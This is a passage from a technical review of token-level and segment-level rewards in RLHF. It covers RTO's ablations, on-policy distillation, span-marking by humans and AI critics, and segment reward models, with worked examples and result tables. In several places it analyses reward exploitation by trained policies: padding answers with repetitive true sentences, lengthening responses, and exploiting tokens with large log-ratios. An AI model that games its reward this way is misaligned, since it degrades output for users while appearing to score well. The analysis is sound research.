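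Zhong and colleagues then trained both algorithms on fractions of the data. RTO matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 performance with about one-eighth of the data and kept improving with more, whereas PPO levelled off early. They do not specify whether they also restricted the data for the DPO and reward models. If they did, RTO needed fewer human comparisons. Otherwise, it only needed fewer prompts for reinforcement learning, which are much cheaper to collect.

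A smaller experiment on Reddit summaries used Pythia 2.8B, with the DPO log-ratios as the only reward and no score at the end. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to DPO's 61% of the time and to PPO's 67% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. PPO was also a weak baseline here, since its summaries won only 41% of comparisons with those of the supervised model it started from.

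These rewards can also be used outside reinforcement learning. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use token rewards from a DPO model in a second round of preference training, and report gains over DPO of up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.

### What the ablations isolate

Zhong and colleagues varied how RTO assigns its token rewards. One version gives the sum of each sentence's token rewards at the end of that sentence, and another gives the sum for the whole response at the last token. A third keeps the rewards on every token but subtracts the sum of the DPO rewards at the end, so that each response's total reward equals the reward model's score, apart from the KL penalty.

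| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO reward on every token (RTO) | 27.0 | 22.5 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| DPO reward at sentence ends | 23.8 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| DPO reward at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| DPO reward as shaping only | 27.5 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 19.9 |

The first three rows differ only in when the reward arrives. A given response earns the same total reward in all three, and each part of that reward depends only on text the policy has already written. The three therefore share a best policy, and with an exact critic they would give the same advantages. The gaps between them come from how PPO handles delayed reward when its critic is inaccurate and $\lambda = 0.95$, as it is here.

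When the policy received all its reward at the last token, it did no better than plain PPO on Arena-Hard and only slightly better on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing part of the reward model's score with DPO's implicit reward evidently didn't help much by itself. Giving rewards at the ends of sentences recovered between 45% and 82% of the difference between the last-token version and RTO, depending on the measure, so a good part of the benefit did not require a separate reward for every token.

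The last row isolates the effect of the DPO reward on the objective. Subtracting the sum at the end turns the log-ratios into potential-based shaping, with $\beta_1$ times the log-ratio of the text so far as the potential. The best policy is then the same as with only the small reward model and the KL penalty. This version scored slightly higher than RTO on one measure and up to 1.5 points lower on the other three. The table has no error bars, so the two are hard to tell apart. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO reward works mainly as shaping, and these numbers support that conclusion.

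These experiments don't show whether the log-ratios have to be accurate. A better critic or uniform smoothing might have given the same benefit. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, uniform smoothing alone produced most of the gain. Zhong and colleagues tried neither uniform smoothing nor $\lambda = 1$.

### The theoretical advantage

Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can exponentially reduce the number of responses a learner has to try. Suppose there are $A$ possible tokens and every response has $H$ of them. The reward for a response is $\log \pi^*(y \mid x)$, where $\pi^*$ is a powerful language model, and the learner has to find the response with the highest reward. It repeatedly picks a response and receives either the total reward or the separate terms $\log \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)$ for each token. The proof assumes that some response has probability at least $A^{-\xi}$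 under $\pi^*$, where $\xi$ is small if $\pi^*$ assigns one response a high probability.

A learner that receives only a total score for each response has to try every response, because one response's score gives no information about the others. With $A$ possible tokens at each of $H$ positions, that takes $A^H$ samples. A learner that receives token rewards can multiply the probabilities along a response. Once the product for an opening falls below $A^{-\xi}$, no continuation can be the best response, so the learner can discard them all. Zhong and colleagues put the number of samples at $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$. With two tokens, three positions and $\xi = 1$, that is 4 samples instead of 8, and the difference grows exponentially with length if $\xi$ is fixed.

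The count is slightly too low. When $\xi = 0$, the judge gives one response a probability of 1. With two tokens and three positions again, the formula gives 2 samples. But a learner may guess the first token wrong in its first sample and the second token wrong in its second, and it will then need a third sample to learn the last token. The correct bound can be larger by a factor of up to $H$, which is negligible compared with $A^H$.

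The assumptions are a bigger problem. The learner starts with no information about which responses are plausible, whereas RLHF starts with a fluent language model. If that model resembled the judge, it would write the best response about once in every $A^{\xi}$ attempts, even with a single score per response. The learner is also given the judge's true token rewards, but RTO has to estimate them from comparisons of whole responses. The proposition does not account for the work of learning these estimates or the effect of errors in them.

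Zhong and colleagues prove a theorem about token rewards learned from comparisons. It applies to a version of RTO that assumes the reward is linear in known features, lowers its estimates where data are scarce and computes the best policy exactly. The algorithm that produced the results above does none of these things. The theorem's error bound shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons if they cover the right kinds of responses, but it contains a constant that grows exponentially with response length unless the total reward stays bounded. The theorem does not compare token rewards with response-level rewards.

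*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes. It finds that if the data cover the relevant responses well enough, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data as responses get longer. Any advantage of denser feedback in practice would then probably come from weaknesses in the algorithms. RTO's ablations fit this account better than they fit the proposition, since moving the same reward to a later position removed most of the gain.

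### The policy that RTO aims at

Without the final score, RTO's objective has a simple solution. Adding the rewards over a whole response gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is the usual problem of maximising a score under a KL penalty, with $\beta_1$ times the DPO log-ratio as the score. The formula from which DPO is derived gives the best policy as

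$$\pi^\dagger(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}.$$

If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the reference model cancels and the best policy is the DPO model. Reinforcement learning would then take extra training to reach a model the trainers already have. If the ratio is below 1, the best policy is a mixture of the reference model and the DPO model. A ratio above 1 moves the policy further from the reference model than DPO did, in the same direction.

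The main experiment uses a ratio of 5. If DPO doubled the probability of one response relative to another, this target multiplies it by $2^5 = 32$ instead. In the two-token example, where only AA scores 1, a model trained with exact DPO at $\beta = 1$ writes AA 47.5% of the time, and a ratio of 5 raises this to 98.0%. The target also amplifies mistakes, so if DPO doubled an answer's relative probability because of a stock phrase in it, that doubling would become a 32-fold increase.

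Increasing the exponent is equivalent to weakening DPO's own KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues trained their DPO model with $\beta = 0.1$. If that model were an exact solution, raising its ratio to the fifth power would give the best policy for the same implicit reward with $\beta = 0.02$. In the summarization experiment, where there was no final score and the exponent was 2, RTO's target was the policy that exact DPO would reach with $\beta = 0.05$. Part of RTO's lead over DPO may therefore come from a weaker KL penalty, which DPO could have used directly.

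The final score multiplies each response's weight by $e^{\beta_3 r(x,y)/\beta_2}$, or $e^{100\,r(x,y)}$ with the main experiment's settings. If the reward model agreed exactly with the DPO model, this factor alone would contribute 10 to the exponent, bringing RTO's total to 15. The shaping-only version's target would have an exponent of 10. Normalisation of the rewards during training may change these figures. The two versions have different targets but similar scores, which makes sense if a single pass over the prompts ends long before the policy gets near either target.

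### A teacher that scores every token

When $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ and there is no final score, the reward for each token is $\beta \log\big(\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi(y_t \mid s_t)\big)$. This is the reward used in on-policy distillation, a method for training one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. The student writes its own responses, and the teacher's probabilities supply a reward for every token:

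$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t).$$

A token loses reward if the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does. The teacher can be any model with the same vocabulary, with or without preference training. *AlignDistil* (2025) uses the connection in the other direction by treating token-level alignment as a form of distillation.

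Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) directly compares distillation with reinforcement learning. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, on maths problems with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The student reached the teacher's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, in fewer than 10 gradient steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute, partly because it worked with shorter responses and smaller batches. But those figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher, and the student only had to copy a good strategy that reinforcement learning had already discovered.

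In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that began the wrong approach but not the wrong answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. Dense rewards are supposed to assign credit this way, but this is a single example.

The quality of the teacher matters as much as the density of the reward. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared different uses of the same pool of maths problems. One small student trained directly on the problems, using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. A second learned by distillation from a larger teacher that had been trained on the problems with reinforcement learning. A third learned from the same larger model before that training. Distillation began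 with the student imitating the teacher's own responses. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the MATH benchmark.

| Training of the student | Qwen3 1.7B (8B teacher) | Llama 3.1 8B (70B teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the original teacher | 71.5 | 55.4 |
| GRPO on the student | 75.9 | 59.8 |
| Distillation from the teacher after reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 62.1 |

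Rewarding every token did worse than giving one reward per answer when the token rewards came from a teacher without task-specific training. With the better teacher, imitation alone brought the Qwen student to 76.0%, and rewarding the student's own tokens added another 3.3 points. The methods used the same labelled problems, but training the larger teacher took more compute.

Distillation normally trains a student to match its teacher, but adjusting the ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ can make the student outperform it. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same family of targets as RTO and varies the ratio between 0 and 1.5. The students were copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teachers were the same model after reinforcement learning on maths or code. At a ratio of 1, the maths student averaged 46.5% on four competition tests, close to the teacher's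 46.0%. At 1.25 it averaged 48.0%, while 100 more steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%. The code student rose from 60.8% to 62.1%, compared with 61.2% for its teacher.

At a ratio of 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens with excessively large log-ratios. Responses also grew longer as the ratio rose, one of the problems RTO's final score is meant to limit. RTO's ratio of 5 is far higher, but the two are not directly comparable because a ratio's effect depends on how far the teacher has already moved from the reference model.

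These methods usually credit each token with its own reward and ignore later rewards. This changes the target unless the ratio is 1. At a ratio of 1 the target stays the same because a student that matches the teacher at every token also matches it on whole responses. In the two-token example with a ratio of 5, treating each token separately would lead the policy to write AA 95.1% of the time instead of 98.0%.

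Thinking Machines calls the distillation reward "unhackable" because a student can maximise it only by behaving as the teacher would. That holds at a ratio of 1, but the student can still learn the teacher's mistakes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) points out that the reward depends only on next-token prediction, not on how the response turns out. It can therefore penalise a correct solution that takes an unusual route and favour a plausible mistake.

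The log-ratio also doesn't reflect a token's absolute probability. In its example, *DIAL-OPD* (2026) considers one token with a probability of 0.08 under the student and 0.8 under the teacher, and another with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001. Both get the same reward, although the teacher strongly favors the first token and would almost never write the second. DPO's log-ratios have the same limitation, so in RTO a very unlikely token that DPO made only slightly less unlikely can get as much reward as one that it made very likely.

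## What is gained when people or AI critics mark parts of a response?

People can show directly what they think of particular sentences by marking the parts of a response they object to, and a capable AI model can imitate this marking. This information can't be recovered from DPO's log-ratios or the shares of a reward model's score, because both come from comparisons of whole responses.

Overall comparisons give a trainer the least information when answers are long and uneven in quality. Suppose one answer about the Eiffel Tower contains a wrong date, while another repeats itself and never mentions the World's Fair. An annotator has to find all three faults and weigh them against each other, but the dataset records only which answer the annotator preferred. Another annotator may find the same faults, weigh them differently and choose the other answer.

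In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty on long answers about news stories, reviews and research papers. Four annotators' overall choices had an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Each comparison took about seven minutes.

### Separate rewards for separate errors

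Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced the approach in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their annotators read a question, some Wikipedia passages and an answer by a small language model, T5-large. They highlighted errors in the answer, marked the passage sentences that contained information it had left out, and corrected it. Wu and colleagues then trained one reward model for each of three categories of error.

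| Category | Unit | Reward model's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Clause (sentences split at commas and semicolons) | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable statements | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole response | Any number | 0.3 |

Annotators seldom highlighted exactly the same words, so the reward models score clauses and sentences instead of exact spans. Annotators also did not check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant or repetitive.

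Each reward arrives at the last token of its unit. If $T_j^k$ is the last token of unit $j$ in category $k$, and $w_k$ is the category's weight, token $t$ receives

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k \sum_j \mathbf{1}[t = T_j^k]\, R_k(x,y,j) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The rest of PPO stays the same. Unlike reward redistribution, this method doesn't preserve the total of an existing score. The marks and weights define a new objective, so the best policy can change.

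Suppose a user asks about the history of the Eiffel Tower, and the policy writes: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for the World's Fair. It remained the world's tallest structure until 1950. The tower opened in the year 1889." The second sentence is false, because the Chrysler Building overtook the tower in 1930, and the third repeats the first. Suppose also that an overall reward model gives the answer −0.2 and the completeness model gives it −0.4, or −0.12 after weighting.

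| Sentence | Overall score | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Sum of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening in 1889 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.5 | – | +0.8 |
| Tallest until 1950 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.2 |
| Opening repeated | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.12 | +0.08 |

The category rewards credit the accurate first sentence and penalize the false one where it ends, although they don't single out the year.

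The repeated sentence still earns a total of 0.2 from relevance and facts, because it is true and truth has more weight than relevance. If the repetition leaves completeness unchanged, the policy gets more reward by writing it than by stopping. This would reverse if the relevance weight were above 0.5, or if the repeated sentence contained a comma, because the relevance penalty would then apply to two clauses.

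### Density and detail in the first experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested a single category, toxicity. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and Perspective, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity from 0 to 1. One policy received a reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous one. Like RED's changes in a running score, this is potential-based shaping, so the experiment tests the timing of the reward without new human judgments.

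The worst of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell faster during training, and the text stayed closer to GPT-2's original fluency. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two runs used different KL coefficients and values of $\lambda$, which the experimenters chose to make fluency similar.

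The question-answering experiment used all three categories. The policy started from supervised training on 1,000 human-written answers, and the category reward models learned from annotations of about 2,850 other answers. For comparison, an ordinary reward model learned from the same annotators' choices between whole answers. The table shows the scores that the same category reward models gave to answers to test questions, including answers from runs with a higher and a lower relevance weight.

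| Training | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Categories, relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| Categories, relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| Categories, relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

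These scores favor the policies trained on them, but human evaluation of answers to 200 test questions agreed with the scores. With the standard weights, the category-trained policy made fewer of both kinds of marked error than the preference-trained one. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest.

The advantage in overall quality was much less certain. Annotators preferred the category-trained policy's answer in 61 comparisons (30.5%) and the other policy's in 49 (24.5%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment changed the timing of the reward, its categories and the human labels at once, so it doesn't show which change reduced the errors.

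Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer, as we would expect from the arithmetic in the Eiffel Tower example. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual model, it gave short, direct answers and made up many of them.

Marking answers did not take long. Annotators needed about six minutes per question to mark one answer, about the same time they needed to compare four answers in all six pairings. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes. CH-Wang and colleagues measured the added time more directly. Their annotators took 419 seconds to compare two answers, and 455 seconds, or 9% more, when they also marked what they liked and disliked. Most of the work is reading the answers carefully, which an overall comparison also requires.

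### AI critics

An AI critic removes most of the human labor. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 reads each response during training and picks out the spans that helped or hurt it. Every token in a good span receives +1 and every token in a bad one −1. PPO adds these rewards, multiplied by a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, to the usual score given at the end of the response.

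In the detoxification test, adding the critic cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation among 25 from 4.4% to 0.7%. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that acted as its own critic cut this chance from 12.5% to 3.7%. On Reddit summaries, the average score given by the reward model rose from 3.25 to 3.88, and human raters preferred the resulting summaries for coverage, coherence and especially factual accuracy.

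Cao and colleagues also ran a control that many studies of dense rewards lack. They gave the critic's rewards to randomly chosen tokens, keeping the proportion of rewarded tokens about the same, and the improvement disappeared. The gain therefore depended on which tokens were rewarded, at least for toxicity, where a few words usually cause the problem. The critic's extra computation didn't explain the gain either, since the Llama 2 policy trained with the critic was less toxic than the one trained with plain PPO for the same total compute.

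*TLCR* (2024) obtains token rewards from edits. GPT-4 sees a preferred and a rejected response and improves the rejected one with as few changes as possible. Tokens that it removes or replaces count as negative, tokens that it adds count as positive, and the rest are neutral. A 7-billion-parameter model, the discriminator, then learns to predict these labels from the preceding text. If it gives token $y_t$ a probability $D(y_t \mid s_t)$ of being positive, PPO uses the reward

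$$r_t = 2D(y_t \mid s_t) - 1.$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 receives a reward of 0, and one with a probability of 0.9 receives 0.8. A policy trained with these rewards scored 5.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.68 for PPO with one score per response. Rounding the rewards to +1, 0 or −1 lowered the score to 4.89. PPO with a single reward learned from GPT-4's edited pairs scored 4.21, so the edits helped only when training used their location.

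Positive and negative rewards have to balance each other. In *TLCR*, training with only the positive rewards made responses longer, because longer responses collected more reward, and training with only the negative rewards made them shorter.

### Critiques, claims and checklists

Later methods require the critic to give an explanation or evidence before it marks anything. In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique and then quotes the good and bad spans that the critique supports. An 8-billion-parameter model learns to produce the critique and the spans, and its marks become rewards of +1 and −1 in PPO.

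| Test | PPO, one score | Span rewards, no prior reasoning | Span rewards, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (overlap with human-written ones) | 26.2 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| Programming problems solved | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

Without the reasoning step, span rewards did worse than a single score on two of the three tests. The harm from careless marks can evidently outweigh the benefit of their finer detail. The summary score also fell, to 19.6, when GPT-4o labeled about 70% of all tokens, including many function words, instead of about 30%. Human feedback, converted to span rewards in the same way, reached 28.6, almost as high as GPT-4o's 29.1.

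Marking parts of a response is useful for factual errors because they often take up very little of the text. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined answers to financial questions and found that unsupported tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average. But among groups of eight responses to the same question, 94.7% contained at least one response with such an error. A single penalty for the whole response would therefore be applied often, and mostly to correct text.

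In *BALTO*, an AI evaluator extracts factual claims from a response, checks them against a reference document and marks the wrong words, such as "11.4%" in a sentence about falling revenue. If $N^-$ tokens are wrong and $N^+$ belong to supported claims, each wrong token gets an advantage of −1 and each supported token gets $N^-/N^+$, so the advantages add up to zero. With two Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, *BALTO* improved faithfulness to the source by an average of 3.1 points over the best competing training method.

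This balance removes the simple incentive to write more or less, but it also gives correct statements a larger reward in answers with more errors. With 100 supported tokens, each gets +0.05 if the answer also has 5 wrong tokens, and +0.20 if it has 20. An answer without errors gives no training signal.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) extends span credit to instructions with several requirements. A trained model estimates how relevant each token is to each requirement. Tokens gain credit in proportion to their relevance when the response meets the requirement, and lose credit in proportion when it doesn't. The method adds this credit, at half weight, to GRPO's usual advantage, and its developers report better instruction-following than with response-level rewards. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses the internal activations of Gemma 3 12B, rather than a critic's written feedback, to locate names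 and other details that the model may have invented and to reward attempts to correct them.

### How reliable are the marks?

Wu and colleagues had two people mark each of 300 answers. The two agreed on the relevance of 83% of clauses, the factual accuracy of 92% of sentences and the completeness of 85% of answers. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Three-quarters of all answers were incomplete, so two people who called answers incomplete at random 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of them. The 15 annotators had also passed a qualification test and could see a human-written reference answer, so ordinary users would probably agree less.

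In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, four annotators had negligible agreement on exact spans and the reasons for marking them. But nobody had to mark every fault, so they didn't necessarily disagree, and one annotator might well have endorsed another's marks.

The marks were still useful for training. A language model rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, and a second model learned to prefer each version to the one before. Human judges gave this second model an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on overall comparisons of the same kind of answers. The result doesn't show how well the marks would work as rewards, because the training used preference optimization rather than reinforcement learning, and the rewriting provided better text as well as better credit assignment.

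When annotators overlook an error, its effect on training depends on the score given to unmarked text. Wu and colleagues give +1 to every unit in which their reward model finds no error, so a missed falsehood is rewarded. *Text2Grad* gives unmarked tokens zero, so a missed error is neither penalized nor rewarded.

Trained critics add their own mistakes. Wu and colleagues' factual reward model was right on 77.8% of sentences, but about 68% of the sentences in its training data had no factual error, so a model that never flagged an error would also have seemed fairly accurate. The *Text2Grad* critic can be compared with GPT-4o, which produced its training labels.

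| Task | Tokens the critic called bad that GPT-4o also called bad | GPT-4o's bad tokens that the critic found |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 58% | 43% |
| General questions | 46% | 22% |
| Code | 84% | 71% |

On general questions, the critic missed most of the bad tokens, and more than half of the tokens it penalized were ones GPT-4o had not labeled bad. Human checks were more favorable, with 82% to 94% agreement across the tasks. *TLCR*'s discriminator predicted 81.4% of token labels correctly, but those labels came from GPT-4's edits, so this figure doesn't measure how often people would agree with the discriminator.

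### Omissions

An annotator can't highlight something that a response leaves out. In one *Text2Grad* example, GPT-4o criticizes a summary for omitting a writer's fear of rejection. It then labels "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the bad spans, so training penalizes those phrases for the omission.

*Rubrics to Tokens* has a similar problem if a response ignores a request for an example. Few tokens are relevant to the missing example, but the method still rescales each requirement's rewards to a standard deviation of 1 within the response. Unless the irrelevant tokens' relevance scores are exactly equal, this magnifies small, meaningless differences between them, although the paper describes it as neutralizing uniformly irrelevant tokens.

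Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring completeness only at the end. They generated the comparisons for training the completeness model automatically, by measuring how well each answer's content matched the passages used in the corrected answer. The model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. They see this as evidence that specific judgments are easier to learn, but labels produced by a rule are also likely to be more consistent than human choices.

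Some of the penalty for an omission can reasonably go to the last token, because the omission becomes final when the policy ends the response. A checklist can also provide earlier rewards, one for each required point when a sentence first covers it. This is potential-based shaping of the final coverage score, and missing points receive no reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts in its reward for this reason, though the score applies to the whole answer.

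Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Refuse to Richness* what happens when training punishes false claims but not omissions. They trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO with several response-level rewards, then measured how many answers had no unsupported sentences and how much of a checklist the answers covered.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
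|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The support-only policy became more reliable partly by making fewer statements. Rewarding additional true statements doesn't fully solve this. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that a policy can then earn reward with true details that have little to do with the question.

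### The price of an error

Adding rewards from different categories determines how much each kind of fault counts relative to the others. With the standard weights of Wu and colleagues, turning a true sentence into a false one lowers the total reward by 1.0, and turning a relevant clause into an irrelevant one lowers it by 0.6, so three false sentences count as much as five irrelevant clauses. Every false sentence gets the same penalty, whether it concerns the height of a tower or the dose of a drug.

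This rate came from the experimenters' search over combinations of weights, not from their annotators. They chose a combination that allowed all three rewards to rise during training. Overall comparisons don't pinpoint a fault, but they reflect how much it mattered to the person choosing. A trainer who collects only category marks loses that information and has to set the weights by judgment.

The right weights also depend on the task. In *From Refuse to Richness*, the support-only reward cut Qwen3-4B's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%. The checklist-only reward, which did worst on factual support, raised it from 20.8% to 37.6%.

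## Can segment rewards be learned from whole-response preferences?

Labels for parts of a response have to come from a person or a capable model. Comparisons of whole responses already exist in large numbers, so several groups have used them to train reward models that score each part separately. These models learn the part scores during training, whereas SCAR and the S2T-RLHF method of Chen and colleagues divide the score of a reward model that is already trained. Christiano and colleagues similarly learned scores for the time steps of video clips from comparisons of whole clips.

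Text has no obvious equivalent of a time step. A tokenizer may split "1889" into "188" and "9", but "188" could also begin the wrong year, 1887. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that such fragments are hard to score because a left-to-right reward model has to score them without the text that follows. An exact value function could credit "188" and then "9" with the change in expected score each produces, but a learned model makes some error at every token. Yin and colleagues therefore score segments, which are short stretches of text meant to express a complete idea.

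### Cutting, scoring and averaging

The supervised fine-tuned model decides where to cut. The entropy of its next-token probabilities measures its uncertainty at each position:

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t).$$

A token starts a new segment if the entropy $H_t$ exceeds a cutoff, which Yin and colleagues set at 1.75 for Microsoft's small Phi-3 models and 2.0 for Llama 3. With natural logarithms, 1.75 is the entropy of an even choice among about six tokens. This assumes that the start of a phrase is harder to predict than its continuation. After "The Eiffel", the model gives "Tower" a probability close to 1, so "Tower" stays in the same segment as "Eiffel".

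This puts the cuts where the model had several likely next tokens, which is a sensible place to assign credit. But if the model gives a wrong year high probability, the year stays in the same segment as the correct words before it and gets the same score.

The reward model then gives each segment $a_j$ a score $r(s_j, a_j)$, where $s_j$ is the prompt and all the text before the segment. Nobody has labelled the segments, so training has to combine the $J$ scores in a response into one:

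$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} r(s_j, a_j).$$

The Bradley–Terry loss applies to $e(x,y)$ just as it does to an ordinary reward model's score. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking through their data, where the preferred responses seemed better on average and not just in total. They caution that other datasets may need a different rule.

### Two sets of scores for one preference

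Suppose people's preferences depend only on the sum of the segment scores, and they prefer the following four-segment answer to another whose scores add up to −0.6.

| Segment | Scores A | Scores B |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| for the World's Fair in Paris | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| and was the tallest structure until 1950. | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| The tower opened in the year 1889. | −0.3 | +0.1 |
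| Sum | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Both sets predict that people choose this answer with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, so both have the same loss. Only set A identifies the false claim and the repetition. Averaging divides both sums by four, so the losses would still be equal. If the four scores were separate numbers that all started at zero, training would produce set B, because the gradient of a sum is the same for every term.

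Any preference for set A has to come from other data. One network scores every segment of every response, so fitting the other responses constrains these four scores. If false claims occur mostly in rejected responses across thousands of prompts, the network predicts the choices better by giving false claims low scores wherever they appear. A rival answer that differs only in "until 1930" would be especially informative, because the other scores would nearly cancel. The last segment's scores might still differ, since they can depend on the text before it.

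Because of that dependence, more data can't remove the ambiguity entirely. As with Q-RM's token scores, a flexible enough network can move credit between segments without changing any sum or average, so the result also depends on how the network generalises. Zhang proves a stronger negative result for agents whose situation includes hidden information. In that case, the text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or harmed.

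The ambiguity would not harm training if PPO maximised the same sum that the reward model fitted. Sets A and B would then differ only by potential-based shaping, which can affect the speed of learning but not the best policy.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) scores each sentence by the change in a running score, as RED does for each token. If all sentences counted equally, the intermediate scores would cancel and the loss wouldn't constrain them at all. To avoid this, the method weights sentences with learned attention weights, which are meant to be larger where the text so far is close in meaning to the finished response. The resulting model beat an ordinary reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench, but that benchmark tests choosing the better of two whole responses, so the result isn't evidence about the sentence scores. The weights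 also depend on the finished response, so later text can change the credit given to an earlier sentence, as in ABC.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds two penalties on the partial scores to the loss. The first is the squared difference between each partial score and the final score, and the second is the squared difference between neighbouring partial scores. The first penalty is minimised when each partial score equals the expected final score given the text so far. This selects one of the many potentials that fit, namely the value of the unfinished text if it continues as the training responses do.

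To test the partial scores, Nikulkov had each model compare only the first halves of two responses. Seven ordinary reward models picked the half from the better response 48% to 60% of the time, close to chance. With the penalties, the range was 58% to 89%, and accuracy on full responses hardly changed. RED uses running scores from ordinary models as rewards, so the doubts about them were justified. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the new model's score fell sharply at the wrong number. Nikulkov expects score changes at single tokens to be noisy and suggests adding them up over sentences.

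Local labels still help a lot. On ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, an 8-billion-parameter version trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9. A model trained on labelled steps scored 78.3, though it was nine times larger. Using Nikulkov's reward model as the critic in PPO as well cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, but did not improve the trained policies.

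### From an average to a sum

Yin and colleagues fit the average of the segment scores, but PPO maximises their sum, so it can favour longer answers that people don't prefer. Suppose people are indifferent between an answer with two segments that score 1 each and the same answer with a harmless third segment. If preferences follow the sum, the third segment must score 0. If they follow the average, it must score 1, and PPO's total reward is then 3 for the padded answer and 2 for the short one. Fitting the average also leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. Adding 10 to every segment's score doesn't change any comparison of averages, but it raises PPO's reward for each additional segment by 10.

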